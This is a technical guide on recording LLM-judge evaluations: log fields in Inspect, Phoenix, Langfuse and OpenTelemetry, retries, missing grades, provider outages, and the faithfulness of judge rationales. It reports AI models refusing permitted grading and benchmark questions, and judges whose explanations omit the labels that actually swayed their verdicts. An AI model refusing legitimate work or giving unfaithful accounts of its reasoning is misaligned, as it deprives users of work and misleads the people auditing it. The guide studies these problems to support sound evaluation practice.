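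Another field holds the raw call, meaning the request and response as the provider's interface handled them. By default, Inspect fills it only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. In the invented evaluation, an auditor would have the messages and output for all 1,000 judge calls but the raw call for only a handful. The messages are enough to answer most questions about a grade, but the raw call matters if someone suspects that Inspect changed the request when converting the messages to the provider's format. The option `--log-model-api` keeps every raw call and seems worth using for any run that evaluators intend to publish.

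A separate score event holds the grade and the reference answer. The score can also include an explanation, but the person who writes the scoring code decides what goes there, so it may not be the judge's rationale. In an example from UK AISI's *Tutorial*, a judge decides whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, and the code stores the evaluated model's full response as the explanation. The judge's reply is in the model event. The example's parser accepts only the word "yes", ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. If the judge wrote "Yes." with a full stop, the item would fail, and an auditor who read only the explanation couldn't find out why. The code also fails any response in which it can't find an answer, without calling the judge. When this happens, the number of grades in the log won't match the number of judge calls.

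Another default is that Inspect's built-in scorer for factual answers has the evaluated model grade itself unless the evaluators name another model. They can name one with the option `--model-role grader=` followed by the model's name, and the tutorial's command uses it to have Gemini 2.5 Pro grade GPT-6 Luna. An evaluator who overlooks this default when comparing three systems would have a different judge for each, so a difference between the pass rates could come from the answers or from the grading. The mistake is visible from the model name in each judge call, so it makes sense to check that name first.

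Auditors can also miss information when they open an Inspect log. To save space, Inspect stores large or repeated texts once, as attachments, and auditors reading the events must have the software restore those texts. Inspect's quick summaries of samples include each score's value but not its explanation. Because the default file format is binary, UK AISI recommends reading logs through its software or converting them to plain JSON with `inspect log dump`. Inspect also lets users edit scores and keeps the earlier values.

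### What Phoenix and Langfuse record

Phoenix is a tool from the company Arize for tracing and evaluating applications built on language models. Its evaluation library traces every run of an evaluator automatically. Arize lists five kinds of content in these traces:

- the input data, which is the material under evaluation;
- the exact prompts sent to the judge;
- the judge's responses, including its stated reasoning;
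- the final scores and their metadata;
- execution details such as timing and retries.

That covers most of what an auditor needs to follow one grade from prompt to result.

Arize also sells Arize AX, a platform with different defaults. It writes an evaluator's results onto the span of the graded answer as a label, a numerical score and an optional explanation. Arize says that explanations are off by default and roughly double the cost of an evaluation with an LLM judge. It also says that a common practice is to turn them on during development and off once the evaluator is stable. This saves money but leaves no rationale for the final results, which are the ones other people are most likely to question.

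Langfuse has created a trace for each run of an LLM judge since 16 October 2025. Each trace contains the exact prompt, the complete response and the token usage, according to Pakzad's announcement, *LLM-as-a-Judge Execution Tracing & Enhanced Observability* (2025). Pakzad says that users previously had to guess why a judge had given a particular score. Evaluations from before 16 October 2025 have no such trace.

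Users can find the judge call behind a score by hovering over the score in the trace view, opening the column of execution traces in the table of scores, looking in the evaluator's logs, or filtering the main tracing table by the judge environment. The `target_trace_id` field in the judge's trace identifies the trace that the judge graded. If the judge graded a single step within that trace, a second field identifies the step.

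When someone edits an evaluator in Langfuse, Langfuse creates a new version and active rules switch to it automatically. A project can also have a default judge model, and changing it changes the judge for every evaluator that uses the default. A monthly average could therefore combine grades from two rubrics or two judge models even though nobody edited the rule that produced them. An auditor needs the rendered prompt and model name from each call's trace to separate the grades afterwards.

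### Conventions that let one tool read another's traces

If a team runs its evaluation in one tool and studies the results in another, both tools must use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, publishes such names for many kinds of program. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for a call to a model and recommends naming it after the operation and the requested model. It also defines standard fields for settings such as temperature, and separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. The separate model fields are useful when a provider's undated name points to a dated version.

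OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes input and output messages, which hold the text of the prompt and response, "Opt-In" because they often contain personal data. Software leaves these messages out unless someone asks for them, and it may also let users filter or shorten them. An evaluation team that turns on OpenTelemetry tracing and changes nothing else could therefore end up with correctly named spans that contain no rendered prompts.

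OpenTelemetry's conventions define a standard event for evaluation results, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, which Greptime (2026), a database company, traces to version 1.38. The event must include the name of the evaluation and, where they apply, a numerical score and a label such as "pass". An explanation is recommended. OpenTelemetry only defines how to record the result and doesn't do any grading itself.

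For an audit, the main weakness of this event is that it has no standard field for the judge call, the judge model or the rubric. Its identifier field refers to the response being evaluated, and the event should sit beneath the span of the call that produced that response. In the invented evaluation, the event could record that the Moon answer passed and why, but an auditor would have no standard way to find the judge prompt that led to that grade. Evaluators can add the judge call's identifier as a custom field, but other tools may not recognise it.

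The conventions are also unfinished. According to OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved*, they now have their own repository, and the project no longer maintains the old page. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the gateway company TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that on 21 August the new repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release. Field names have already changed, for example from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name` for the provider. Evaluators who use the conventions should record which version they followed, or a later reader may search for a field under the wrong name.

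OpenInference, a related set of conventions that Arize's products use, assigns each span a kind. An EVALUATOR span represents a call to something that evaluates a model's output, a PROMPT span represents filling in a template, and an LLM span represents the model call itself. These kinds match the steps of grading quite well. An LLM span commonly holds the model's name, the messages and the settings, although OpenInference requires only the span kind and the name of the AI system or product.

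OpenTelemetry software can carry OpenInference spans, but a reader may still have to translate the field names. Arize AX stores a grade in a field such as `eval.correctness.label`, while the OpenTelemetry event uses `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label`. Matching meanings is harder than matching names. Wang and colleagues conclude from their survey that records with the same structure don't necessarily mean the same thing. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a score of 1, which could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. The explanation field in the Inspect tutorial could also be misread, because it holds the evaluated model's answer. Software could copy it into a standard explanation field without any error, and readers would then mistake the answer for the judge's reasoning.

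### The defaults compared

The table compares what the three tools capture by default with what the OpenTelemetry conventions specify. "Not listed" means the product's description of its judge traces doesn't mention the field, though the product may still store it.

| Part of the record | Inspect | Phoenix | Langfuse | OpenTelemetry conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered prompt | Yes, as messages | Yes | Yes | Opt-in |
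| Judge's response | Yes | Yes | Yes | Opt-in |
| Raw exchange with the provider | First few calls per model, and errors | Not listed | Not listed | No field |
| Judge model | Yes, with its role | Not listed | Not listed | Requested and returned names |
| Settings | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Recommended |
| Reused response from a local cache | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | No field |
| Grade | Yes | Yes | Yes | Separate event |
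| Judge's rationale | In the response; the explanation field depends on the scoring code | Yes | Yes | Recommended |
| Way from the grade to the judge call | Same sample's events | Same trace | Direct link | No field |

All three tools keep the rendered prompt and the response, which can't be recreated later. None is described as recording a parser version or separate hashes for the rubric, template and answer, so a team that wants the full record described earlier will probably have to add those fields itself. For a new evaluation, Inspect's log comes closest to that record without extra work. A team that already monitors its application with Phoenix or Langfuse can reasonably keep using it, as long as it checks that the traces include the judge's model name and settings.

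### Testing the recorder

A documented field can still be empty in the log, and the best way to find out is to use the log as an auditor would. Before the main run, the evaluators grade a small pilot set, pick ten items and ask a colleague who didn't write the grading code to rebuild their grades. The colleague gets the task log, the judge log and the version of the code named in the records, but can't ask questions or call the judge again.

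For each item, a colleague finds the judge call and checks that the prompt contains the rubric, the right question and the same answer as the task log. The colleague then checks the judge's model name and settings, runs the parser on the raw output, compares the result with the stored grade, and writes down anything that was missing or had to be guessed.

Some of the ten items should be awkward cases chosen deliberately, such as the longest answer and a response reused from a cache. In the invented evaluation, 3% of the grades are missing, and ten random items would include no missing grades about 74% of the time (0.97^10). The evaluators can also create awkward cases by setting a very low output limit, so that a judge's response breaks off before the grade, and by stopping the program halfway through the pilot to see what a crash leaves behind.

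A first attempt on the invented evaluation might turn out like this:

| Items | What the colleague found | What to change in the recorder |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Everything needed to rebuild the grade | Nothing |
| 1 | An answer shorter in the prompt than in the task log, with no explanation | Save a marker when code shortens an answer |
| 1 | A reused response with no date or model name | Save the identifier of the original call |
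| 1 | A missing grade with no cause | Save the error or the reason the response ended |
| 1 | Two judge calls after a restart, and no sign of which one counted | Save the call identifier with the grade |

Six out of ten would be a poor result for a published evaluation, but all four faults are easy to fix before the main run, and some would be impossible to fix afterwards.

Checking ten items can reveal a field that the recorder never saves, but it will usually miss a rare fault. If one record in a hundred were defective, ten random records would all be sound about 90% of the time. After the main run, a short script should check the whole log to confirm that every item has exactly one final grade, that every grade based on a judge call points to a call in the log, and that every request has either a response or an error. Its totals should be 640 passes, 330 fails and 30 missing grades. If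 they differ, the log is incomplete or the published 64.0% came from a different run.

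## Recording timings, retries and missing grades

In the invented evaluation, the totals in the judge log show that 30 of the 1,000 grades are missing. To find out why, and whether anything went wrong with the other 970, the evaluators need to know when each judge call happened and how many attempts it took.

### Which times to record

Here are the timings of one invented judge call that needed two attempts:

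```
"queued_at": "2026-09-14T10:41:02.1Z",
"attempts": [
  {
    "sent_at":  "2026-09-14T10:41:05.3Z",
    "ended_at": "2026-09-14T10:42:05.3Z",
    "outcome":  "timeout"
  },
  {
    "sent_at":        "2026-09-14T10:42:09.4Z",
    "first_token_at": "2026-09-14T10:42:10.6Z",
    "last_token_at":  "2026-09-14T10:42:13.9Z",
    "outcome":        "complete",
    "stop_reason":    "end of response",
    "output_tokens":  58
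  }
]
```

The item took almost 72 seconds, but the judge needed only 4.5 seconds to answer the second attempt. Before that, the request spent 3.2 seconds in the evaluators' own queue, the first attempt got no answer for 60 seconds, and the software paused for 4.1 seconds before it tried again. An auditor who had only the start and end times would probably conclude that the judge was slow.

Software can record when the first token arrives only if the provider streams the response, sending it piece by piece. Without streaming, the log has only the time the whole response arrived. For a reasoning model, the wait for the first visible token usually includes the time spent reasoning.

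Some problems leave a recognisable pattern in these fields:

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Many attempts end after exactly 60 seconds with no output | The evaluators' own timeout | The error message |
| Several attempts fail almost at once, with growing pauses between them | The provider's rate limit | The error code |
| A full response arrives within a few milliseconds | A stored response from a local cache | The cache marker |
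| The output has exactly the maximum number of tokens and no grade | The token limit cut the judge off | The stop reason |
| Tokens start to arrive but the response never finishes | A broken connection | The error message |
| From one moment on, all responses are faster or slower | A change in the served model or its hardware | The returned model name, though it may not change |

Timings alone are only clues, so the last column matters. These problems happen at large providers. OpenAI's *We’re seeing elevated latency, timeouts, and interrupted streaming* (2026) describes about two hours of them on 27 July, affecting two small models.

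Inspect also stores the working time of the successful attempt. Evaluators can subtract this from the call's total time to estimate how long the call spent waiting and retrying. However, the fields UK AISI lists for a model call don't include a separate time or cause for each failed attempt, so evaluators would have to log those themselves.

### Finding the grades that a provider's fault affected

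A provider may discover that its models were giving bad responses weeks earlier. Evaluators can't identify the affected grades from the model snapshot, because a fault in the software that runs a model leaves the model's name and weights unchanged. The responses may also look normal. Evaluators therefore need the time of each call to separate grades made during the fault from those made before or after it.

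Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a good test case, in which three bugs overlapped in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but the share grew after a routine change on 29 August and reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second bug corrupted output, for example by putting Thai or Chinese characters into English responses. The third, in the step that selects the next token, sometimes excluded the most probable token.

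The third bug is especially worrying for a judge because it could reverse a grade while leaving the output readable and raising no error. If the judge is about to write PASS and that token is dropped, the next most probable token could well be FAIL. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this, since Anthropic had already found in December 2024 that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token at that setting.

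Evaluators who used one of these models as a judge would need to regrade the following calls. Where Anthropic's published dates differ, the table uses the wider window.

| Judge and route | Calls to regrade (2025) | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, Claude API | 5 August to 16 September | Wrong servers; corrupted output from 25 August to 2 September; possibly faulty token selection |
| Sonnet 4, Amazon Bedrock | 12 August to 18 September | Wrong servers, for at most 0.18% of requests |
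| Sonnet 4, Google Vertex AI | 27 August to 16 September | Wrong servers, for less than 0.0004% of requests |
| Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, Claude API | 25 to 28 August | Corrupted output |
| Haiku 3.5, Claude API | 25 August to 5 September | Faulty token selection |
| Opus 3, Claude API | 25 August to 12 September | Probably faulty token selection |

Suppose a team had made 1,000 judge calls to Sonnet 4 through the Claude API on 10 September. The day before, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, had listed 4 September as the end of the first bug, so the team would have had no reason to doubt its grades. According to the postmortem a week later, Anthropic only began to deploy the fix on 4 September, and the rollout to its own platform and Vertex AI took until 16 September. The team would now have to count its run among those the bug may have affected.

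At the initial rate of 0.8%, about 8 of the 1,000 calls would have gone to the wrong servers, and at the worst hour's rate about 160. Neither rate reliably indicates how many were affected on 10 September. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so the affected calls may have come in clusters. Since the team can't tell which calls were affected, it has to regrade all 1,000. On Vertex AI, the expected number of affected calls in 1,000 was below 0.004, and regrading would be a waste of money.

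For some faults, recording the exact time of each call saves a lot of work. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice that dates the trouble with Opus 4.1 from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August. With exact times in the log, an auditor could rule out any Opus 4.1 call made on the morning of the 25th, which dates alone would not allow. A margin of a few hours is still sensible, or a day if the provider gives only dates, because providers revise these windows as they learn more.

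Time zones can also cause mistakes. OpenAI (2026) reported high error rates between about 4:26 and 4:56 PM Pacific time on 4 March. That was about 00:26 to 00:56 UTC on 5 March, so an evaluator who searched a UTC log for the afternoon of 4 March would miss them.

The record must include how the judge was called, whether through the API or through agent software, as well as the provider. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another set of complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API. A team that called its judge through the affected software would have to check its grades, while a team that called the same model through the API would not.

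### What 30 missing grades do to a pass rate

The published pass rate of 64.0% counts the 30 missing grades as fails. If all 30 answers deserved a pass, the rate would be 670 out of 1,000, or 67.0%. So the rate lies between 64.0% and 67.0%, as long as the other 970 grades do not change. The width of this range always equals the share of missing grades, here 3%.

Dropping the 30 items instead of counting them as fails gives 66.0%, but it assumes that the ungraded answers would have passed at the same rate as the rest. Whether that's plausible depends on why the grades are missing.

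Suppose 26 of the 30 missing grades come from a single twelve-minute window, from 10:40 to 10:52. The provider was slow, much as OpenAI was for half an hour in March, and judge calls for the longest answers exceeded the 60-second timeout. Shorter answers in the same window still got their grades. Splitting the log by answer length gives this:

| Answers | Passed | Failed | Missing | Pass rate among graded answers |
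|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 longest | 30 | 44 | 26 | 40.5% |
| Other 900 | 610 | 286 | 4 | 68.1% |
| All 1,000 | 640 | 330 | 30 | 66.0% |

The longest answers do much worse than the others. They make up 10% of the evaluation, but only 7.6% of the graded items (74 of 970). Dropping the answers with missing grades mostly removes ones that were likely to fail, so 66.0% is probably too high.

A better estimate applies each group's pass rate to its own missing grades. That gives about 10.5 passes among the 26 and 2.7 among the other 4, for a total of about 653 passes, or 65.3%. This could still be off, because the long answers that timed out may be the longest ones and may differ from the 74 that got grades. If long answers had been better than short ones, the bias would have gone the other way.

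If the provider had failed every call in those twelve minutes, and the evaluators had sent the items in random order, dropping the missing grades would have been fairly harmless, because the lost items would have been a random sample. The bias comes from the link between failed calls and length, which the evaluators can find only if they have both the times and the answers.

A difference of one or two points can reverse a ranking. A second system with a pass rate of 65.5% and no missing grades would rank above the first system if the first is scored at 64.0%, but below it at 66.0%. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5* shows how large the effect can get when the evaluated model itself refuses to answer.

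*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compares four models on medical benchmarks, including MedQA, where Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions. When refusals were counted as wrong, Fable 5 ranked last on every benchmark where it refused a substantial share of questions, but it ranked first when they were excluded. The refusals weren't concentrated on hard questions, since all three other models answered correctly on 83% of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 missed.

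Counting missing grades as fails is cautious when a pass is the desired outcome. When the evaluation measures something harmful, the same rule makes the system look better than it is. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often models comply with requests. It counts a trial as "complied" only if both judges say so, and treats a missing verdict as "not complied". The rule is clear and drops no trial, but any missing verdict on a response that did comply lowers the measured compliance rate. Evaluators can avoid arguments about the direction of the bias by publishing the number of missing grades and the full range of possible results next to the main result.

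### Fallback scores that hide failures

Some evaluation code enters a fixed score when it can't read the judge's response. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied the confidence scores of twelve open models they ran themselves and one commercial model. Each judge had to rate the correctness of 320 answers with a number between 0 and 1, in at most eight tokens. If a response had no number or the call crashed, the code entered a neutral 0.5 and kept the item.

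Afrin and Shihab had chosen this rule in advance, but their first runs of the eight main judges didn't log how often it applied. They had to score everything again with a marker for each failure. The new scores were identical to the old ones, so the new failure counts also held for the original runs. Gemma-2 failed on 20.6% of items and Phi-3 on 14.1%. TinyLlama failed on 0.3%, which is a single item, and the other five never failed.

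Excluding the failures instead of entering 0.5 moved the average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.008 and changed no conclusion. The researchers could establish this only because their judges were open models with fixed settings that gave the same output when rerun. A team with a commercial judge might get different responses the second time, or find that the provider had retired the model. Recording one extra field in the first run would have made the rescore unnecessary.

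The failure rate also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Across three prompts with the same meaning, it ranged from 1.8% to 10.7% overall, and with one of them Gemma-2 failed 59% of the time. In a test on a second set of answers, forcing the judges to write only digits almost eliminated failures by Gemma-2 and Phi-3, but two judges that had never failed on that set without this constraint failed on 92 and 112 of the 320 items with it.

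A fallback score of 0.5 isn't really neutral. In one analysis, Afrin and Shihab accept any answer that scores at least 0.5, so an unreadable judge response with an uncorrected fallback score counts as an acceptance. In the invented evaluation, giving half a point to each of the 30 missing grades would produce another pass rate, 65.5%. An auditor who saw only the scores would also mistake a judge that often failed to answer for one that was often unsure. If evaluators use a fallback, the record should keep the missing status and the substituted score in separate fields.

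### When the judge refuses to grade

Refusals cause more trouble than timeouts because they depend on the content being graded. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied automated safety tests in which one model invents a scenario and plays it out with the model under test. Two judges, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were asked to rate the first model's side of 893 transcripts on eight characteristics, such as how much pressure it applied. Opus 5 declined to rate 126 transcripts (14%), most of them about cyberattacks or about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9 (1%).

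The researchers averaged the two judges' ratings, used the single rating where only one judge gave one, and dropped transcripts that neither judge rated. This keeps nearly all the data, but many of the most sensitive transcripts have a rating only from GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol always rated one point higher than Opus 5, those transcripts would score half a point higher than the others only because Opus 5 gave no rating. An auditor can check for this only if the log records each judge's rating separately.

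For their main results, Ahlqvist and colleagues instead dropped a scenario for a judge under every method in the comparison if that judge refused it under one method. This makes the comparison fair, since each judge's results cover the same scenarios under every method. But the results then leave out the scenarios the judge wouldn't grade, which may be the ones a safety team cares about most.

Evaluators can check whether refusals cluster by comparing the share of grades missing from each group, which takes the group's size into account. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Opus 4.8 judged 100 responses that people had already labelled, and the provider's content controls left no readable result for 5 of them. People had labelled four of those five as non-compliant with the user's request. 77 of the 100 responses had this label, so a random loss of five would include about four of them.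 The five cases show no sign of a pattern, but they are too few to rule one out.

The cause of a refusal may remain unknown. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked Opus 5.5 to choose between a sure option and a gamble. In one task, it refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first, and the safety filter returned a refusal code without a reason. Opus 5.5 was the model under test, but a judge that compares two answers could conceivably also refuse more often in one order than in the other. The record of a refusal should therefore include the exact prompt and any code the provider returned.

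### Rules for retries

A retry is harmless when the first attempt failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the grade. It becomes a problem when evaluators, or their code, can choose between grades. They should write down the retry rule before the main run, and for the invented evaluation it might look like this:

- After a timeout, rate limit, server error or broken connection, send the same request again, up to three times, with a longer pause each time.
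- After a response cut off by the token limit, try once more with double the limit and record the new limit.
- After a refusal, don't retry. Record the grade as missing and ask a person to grade the answer separately.
- Keep the first readable grade, whatever it is, even if a late response to an earlier attempt arrives afterwards.

The log should keep every attempt under this rule, including failed ones. With the first line in place, most of the 26 timeouts would probably have ended in ordinary grades, although three quick retries can all fall within the same twelve minutes. Requests that still time out are worth sending once more at the end of the run, as long as the rule allows it.

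Refusals need their own line because some disappear on a second try. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score a pseudo-scientific statement. In one test, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs at temperature zero, although other runs of the same version returned a score. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of refusal, allowing two retries would leave only 2.7% of cases without a score (0.3³). The final results would then make it look as if the judge almost never refuses. A team may still retry refusals, but it should report how many there were on the first attempt.

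Evaluators should never retry because they dislike a grade. A judge can grade the same answer differently on a second call, so selective retries push the score in one direction. If someone reran only the 330 fails and 10% of them then passed, the pass rate would rise from 64.0% to 67.3% without any change in the answers. Rerunning the passes as well would have turned some of them into fails.

Code can do the same thing without anyone intending it. Suppose the software retries whenever the judge's explanation is shorter than 20 words, and the judge tends to write shorter explanations for fails than for passes. Failed answers then get more chances to pass, even though the retry rule doesn't use the grade. An auditor can detect this by comparing how often first-attempt passes and fails were retried, but only if the log keeps the discarded grades.

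The libraries that providers supply for calling their models often retry failed requests automatically and return only the last response, so the evaluators' wrapper can't record the earlier attempts. The evaluators should turn off automatic retries and retry failed requests in their own code, so that the log contains every attempt.

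## How far to trust the judge's recorded reasoning

When auditors find a surprising grade, they usually read the judge's explanation first. In the invented evaluation, the Moon answer passed with the explanation that it gives equal times for one rotation and one orbit. That is true of the answer and fits the rubric, but it may not be why the answer passed. How far an auditor can rely on such text depends partly on what kind of text it is.

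### Four kinds of text that logs call "reasoning"

A language model can base each token only on what came before it, so a rationale can influence the grade only if the judge writes the rationale first. This order is easy to overlook in structured output. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked judges to put the chosen response in the first field and the reason in the second, so the judges explained choices they had already written down.

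A reasoning model may decide on a grade in its reasoning trace before it writes the rationale, even when the rationale precedes the grade in its output. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into models' traces and found that the hints changed the answers, but the models' later explanations didn't always disclose this effect. Evaluators often receive only a summary of the trace, or no trace at all.

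| Text | Can it influence the grade? | Does the evaluator receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale before the grade | Yes, though a reasoning model may have decided earlier | Yes, if the prompt asks for it |
| Rationale after the grade | No | Yes, if the prompt asks for it |
| Full reasoning trace | Yes | From some open-weight models, rarely from hosted ones |
| Provider's summary of the trace | No, it's a rewrite of the text that can | Often only on request |

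OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that users see only summaries of the reasoning of models such as o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss can return the whole trace, but according to *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI's hosted models won't offer this for now. Anthropic omits the reasoning text by default on Claude 5 and later models and returns a summary if the user asks for one. An evaluator who switches to one of these Claude models as the judge and keeps the default will get records with no reasoning text.

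Anthropic's *Extended thinking* warns that the company may change how it summarises reasoning, so two summaries from different months may differ even if the underlying reasoning was similar. Summaries can also be missing. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* describes this as known behaviour for o3 and o3-pro under certain conditions, particularly when the request includes tools. In another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, JD42 reported that one summary setting had stopped returning anything. An empty summary field therefore doesn't show that the judge graded without reasoning.

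A few extra fields in the judge record prevent most of the confusion:

```
"rationale_position": "before grade",     // or "after grade"
"reasoning_text_type": "provider summary", // or "full trace", "none"
"summary_requested": "detailed",
"billed_output_tokens": 310
```

The last field helps because Anthropic charges for the full reasoning, so if it bills for 310 tokens and the visible response has 50, most of the output was probably hidden reasoning.

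### Labels that change the verdict

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the grade. A faithful explanation can still seem implausible to an expert. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, extracted the passages that drove a text classifier's predictions about human rights cases. The passages scored well on faithfulness but differed substantially from the reasons legal experts would give. With LLM judges, the usual worry is the reverse, that an expert would accept the explanation even though something else produced the grade.

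Nobody can read the real reasons off a model directly. Researchers instead change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict and the explanation change with it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, did this with labels attached to summaries. They call a judge cue-invariant if, for fixed texts X, an irrelevant cue C makes no difference to the probability of a verdict r:

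Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

The measurable properties of the explanation should stay the same too.

The judges were five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each comparing 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most experiments both summaries came from the same language model and differed only in wording. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The researchers then varied the labels:

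- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** summary 1 carries the label "LLM" and summary 2 the label "TradML", for traditional machine learning. With two summaries from one language model, the second label is false despite the condition's name.
- **Flip:** the same labels, swapped.
- **Placebo:** credible-looking badges that carry no information.
- **Reveal-After:** the judge decides with the swapped labels, then sees the original ones and decides again.

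With a plain prompt that asked for a verdict and then a short explanation, the judges chose summary 1 this many times out of 1,000:

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

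Labels that had nothing to do with quality changed hundreds of verdicts. In the Flip column, where the labels were swapped, every judge still chose summary 1 more often than it had without labels, although a preference for the label "LLM" should have pushed the judges towards summary 2. Tapwal and colleagues call this strong anchoring, but elsewhere their main measure puts it near zero. The table is good evidence that labels changed the verdicts, but it doesn't reliably show which label the judges preferred. When the two summaries were identical, the labels had almost no effect, and the judges called a tie in 976 to 987 of 1,000 cases.

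The evidence about the explanations is weaker. For cases where the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues compared the explanations given with and without labels, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). The explanations differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the paper's formula, that would mean a cosine similarity of about −0.5, which is strange for two explanations of the same choice, so the figure is hard to interpret. On a second measure, the share of explanations whose wording leaned towards the label was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama and at most 0.10 for the others.

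The paper tests two remedies. One is an instruction to the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. With this instruction, judges called ties in 710 to 840 blind comparisons, closer to what people did. In the Truth condition, ties fell to between 76 and 215 and most of the lost ties went to summary 1, so a list of criteria alone evidently didn't keep the verdicts from changing between conditions.

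The other remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge write notes with quotations on each criterion, locks the notes, and then asks for scores and a verdict based on them. The number of ties barely changed, from 824–937 without labels to 825–925 in the Truth condition. In the Reveal-After condition, judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% under the plain prompt. However, a judge that called every pair a tie would look perfectly stable on this test. Before adopting the method, an evaluator should check that judges using it still pick the better answer when there is one.

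Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge most of the other limits. They studied only pairwise comparisons of summaries, and they report no confidence intervals, variation across random seeds or measured cost. Their explanation measures depend on the scoring software. They also regard cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation, so a judge could ignore every label and still give the wrong reasons.

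### Explanations that omit the cause, and explanations that help

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether judges mention the label that swayed them. Six judges compared pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of short stories, 100 of each, with labels such as "written recently (in 2025)" and "written a long time ago (in 1950)". GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when it had the recent label and 42% when it had the old one, but none of its explanations mentioned the date. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories shifted by 71 percentage points, and its explanations didn't mention the date either.

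On factual questions, Gemma did mention the dates in 46% of its explanations and Qwen in 57%, and their verdicts shifted about as much as GPT-4o's. With labels for the author's ethnicity, Gemma mentioned the label in 25% of explanations and Qwen in 46%, while their choices shifted by 0 and −3 points, respectively. An explanation can therefore omit a factor that mattered or name one that seems to have made hardly any difference. The labels may have affected more individual choices than these shifts suggest, because the shifts are net figures in which opposite changes cancel out.

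Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result by asking whether explanations help anyone predict what a model will do next. Eighteen models made decisions about described cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. Other models then predicted each decision on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

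gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same decision, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanations carry some information an outside observer lacks. The conclusion also held for reasoning traces.

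But 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors into wrong predictions. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Marioriyad and colleagues planted an influence that a judge ought to ignore and looked for it in the explanation, while Mayne and colleagues measured whether explanations convey anything about ordinary influences. Mayne's models weren't grading answers, so the size of the gain may not carry over to judges. Still, it seems reasonable to treat a rationale as a useful hint about how a judge grades in general, but as weak evidence about any single grade.

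### What an auditor can do with a rationale

A rationale can expose a mistake even if it's unfaithful, because the auditor can compare it with the answer and the rubric. Suppose the judge had failed the Moon answer. Each of these invented rationales would reveal a different fault:

| Rationale | What the auditor checks | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer claims that the Moon does not rotate." | The answer, which begins "The Moon does rotate" | The judge misread the answer |
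| "The answer gives the period as 'about 37 days'." | A text search, which finds only "about 27 days" | The quotation isn't in the answer |
| "The answer does not use the term tidal locking." | The rubric, which doesn't require the term | The judge applied a rule of its own |

None of these findings proves that the fault caused the fail, but each is a good reason to grade the answer again.

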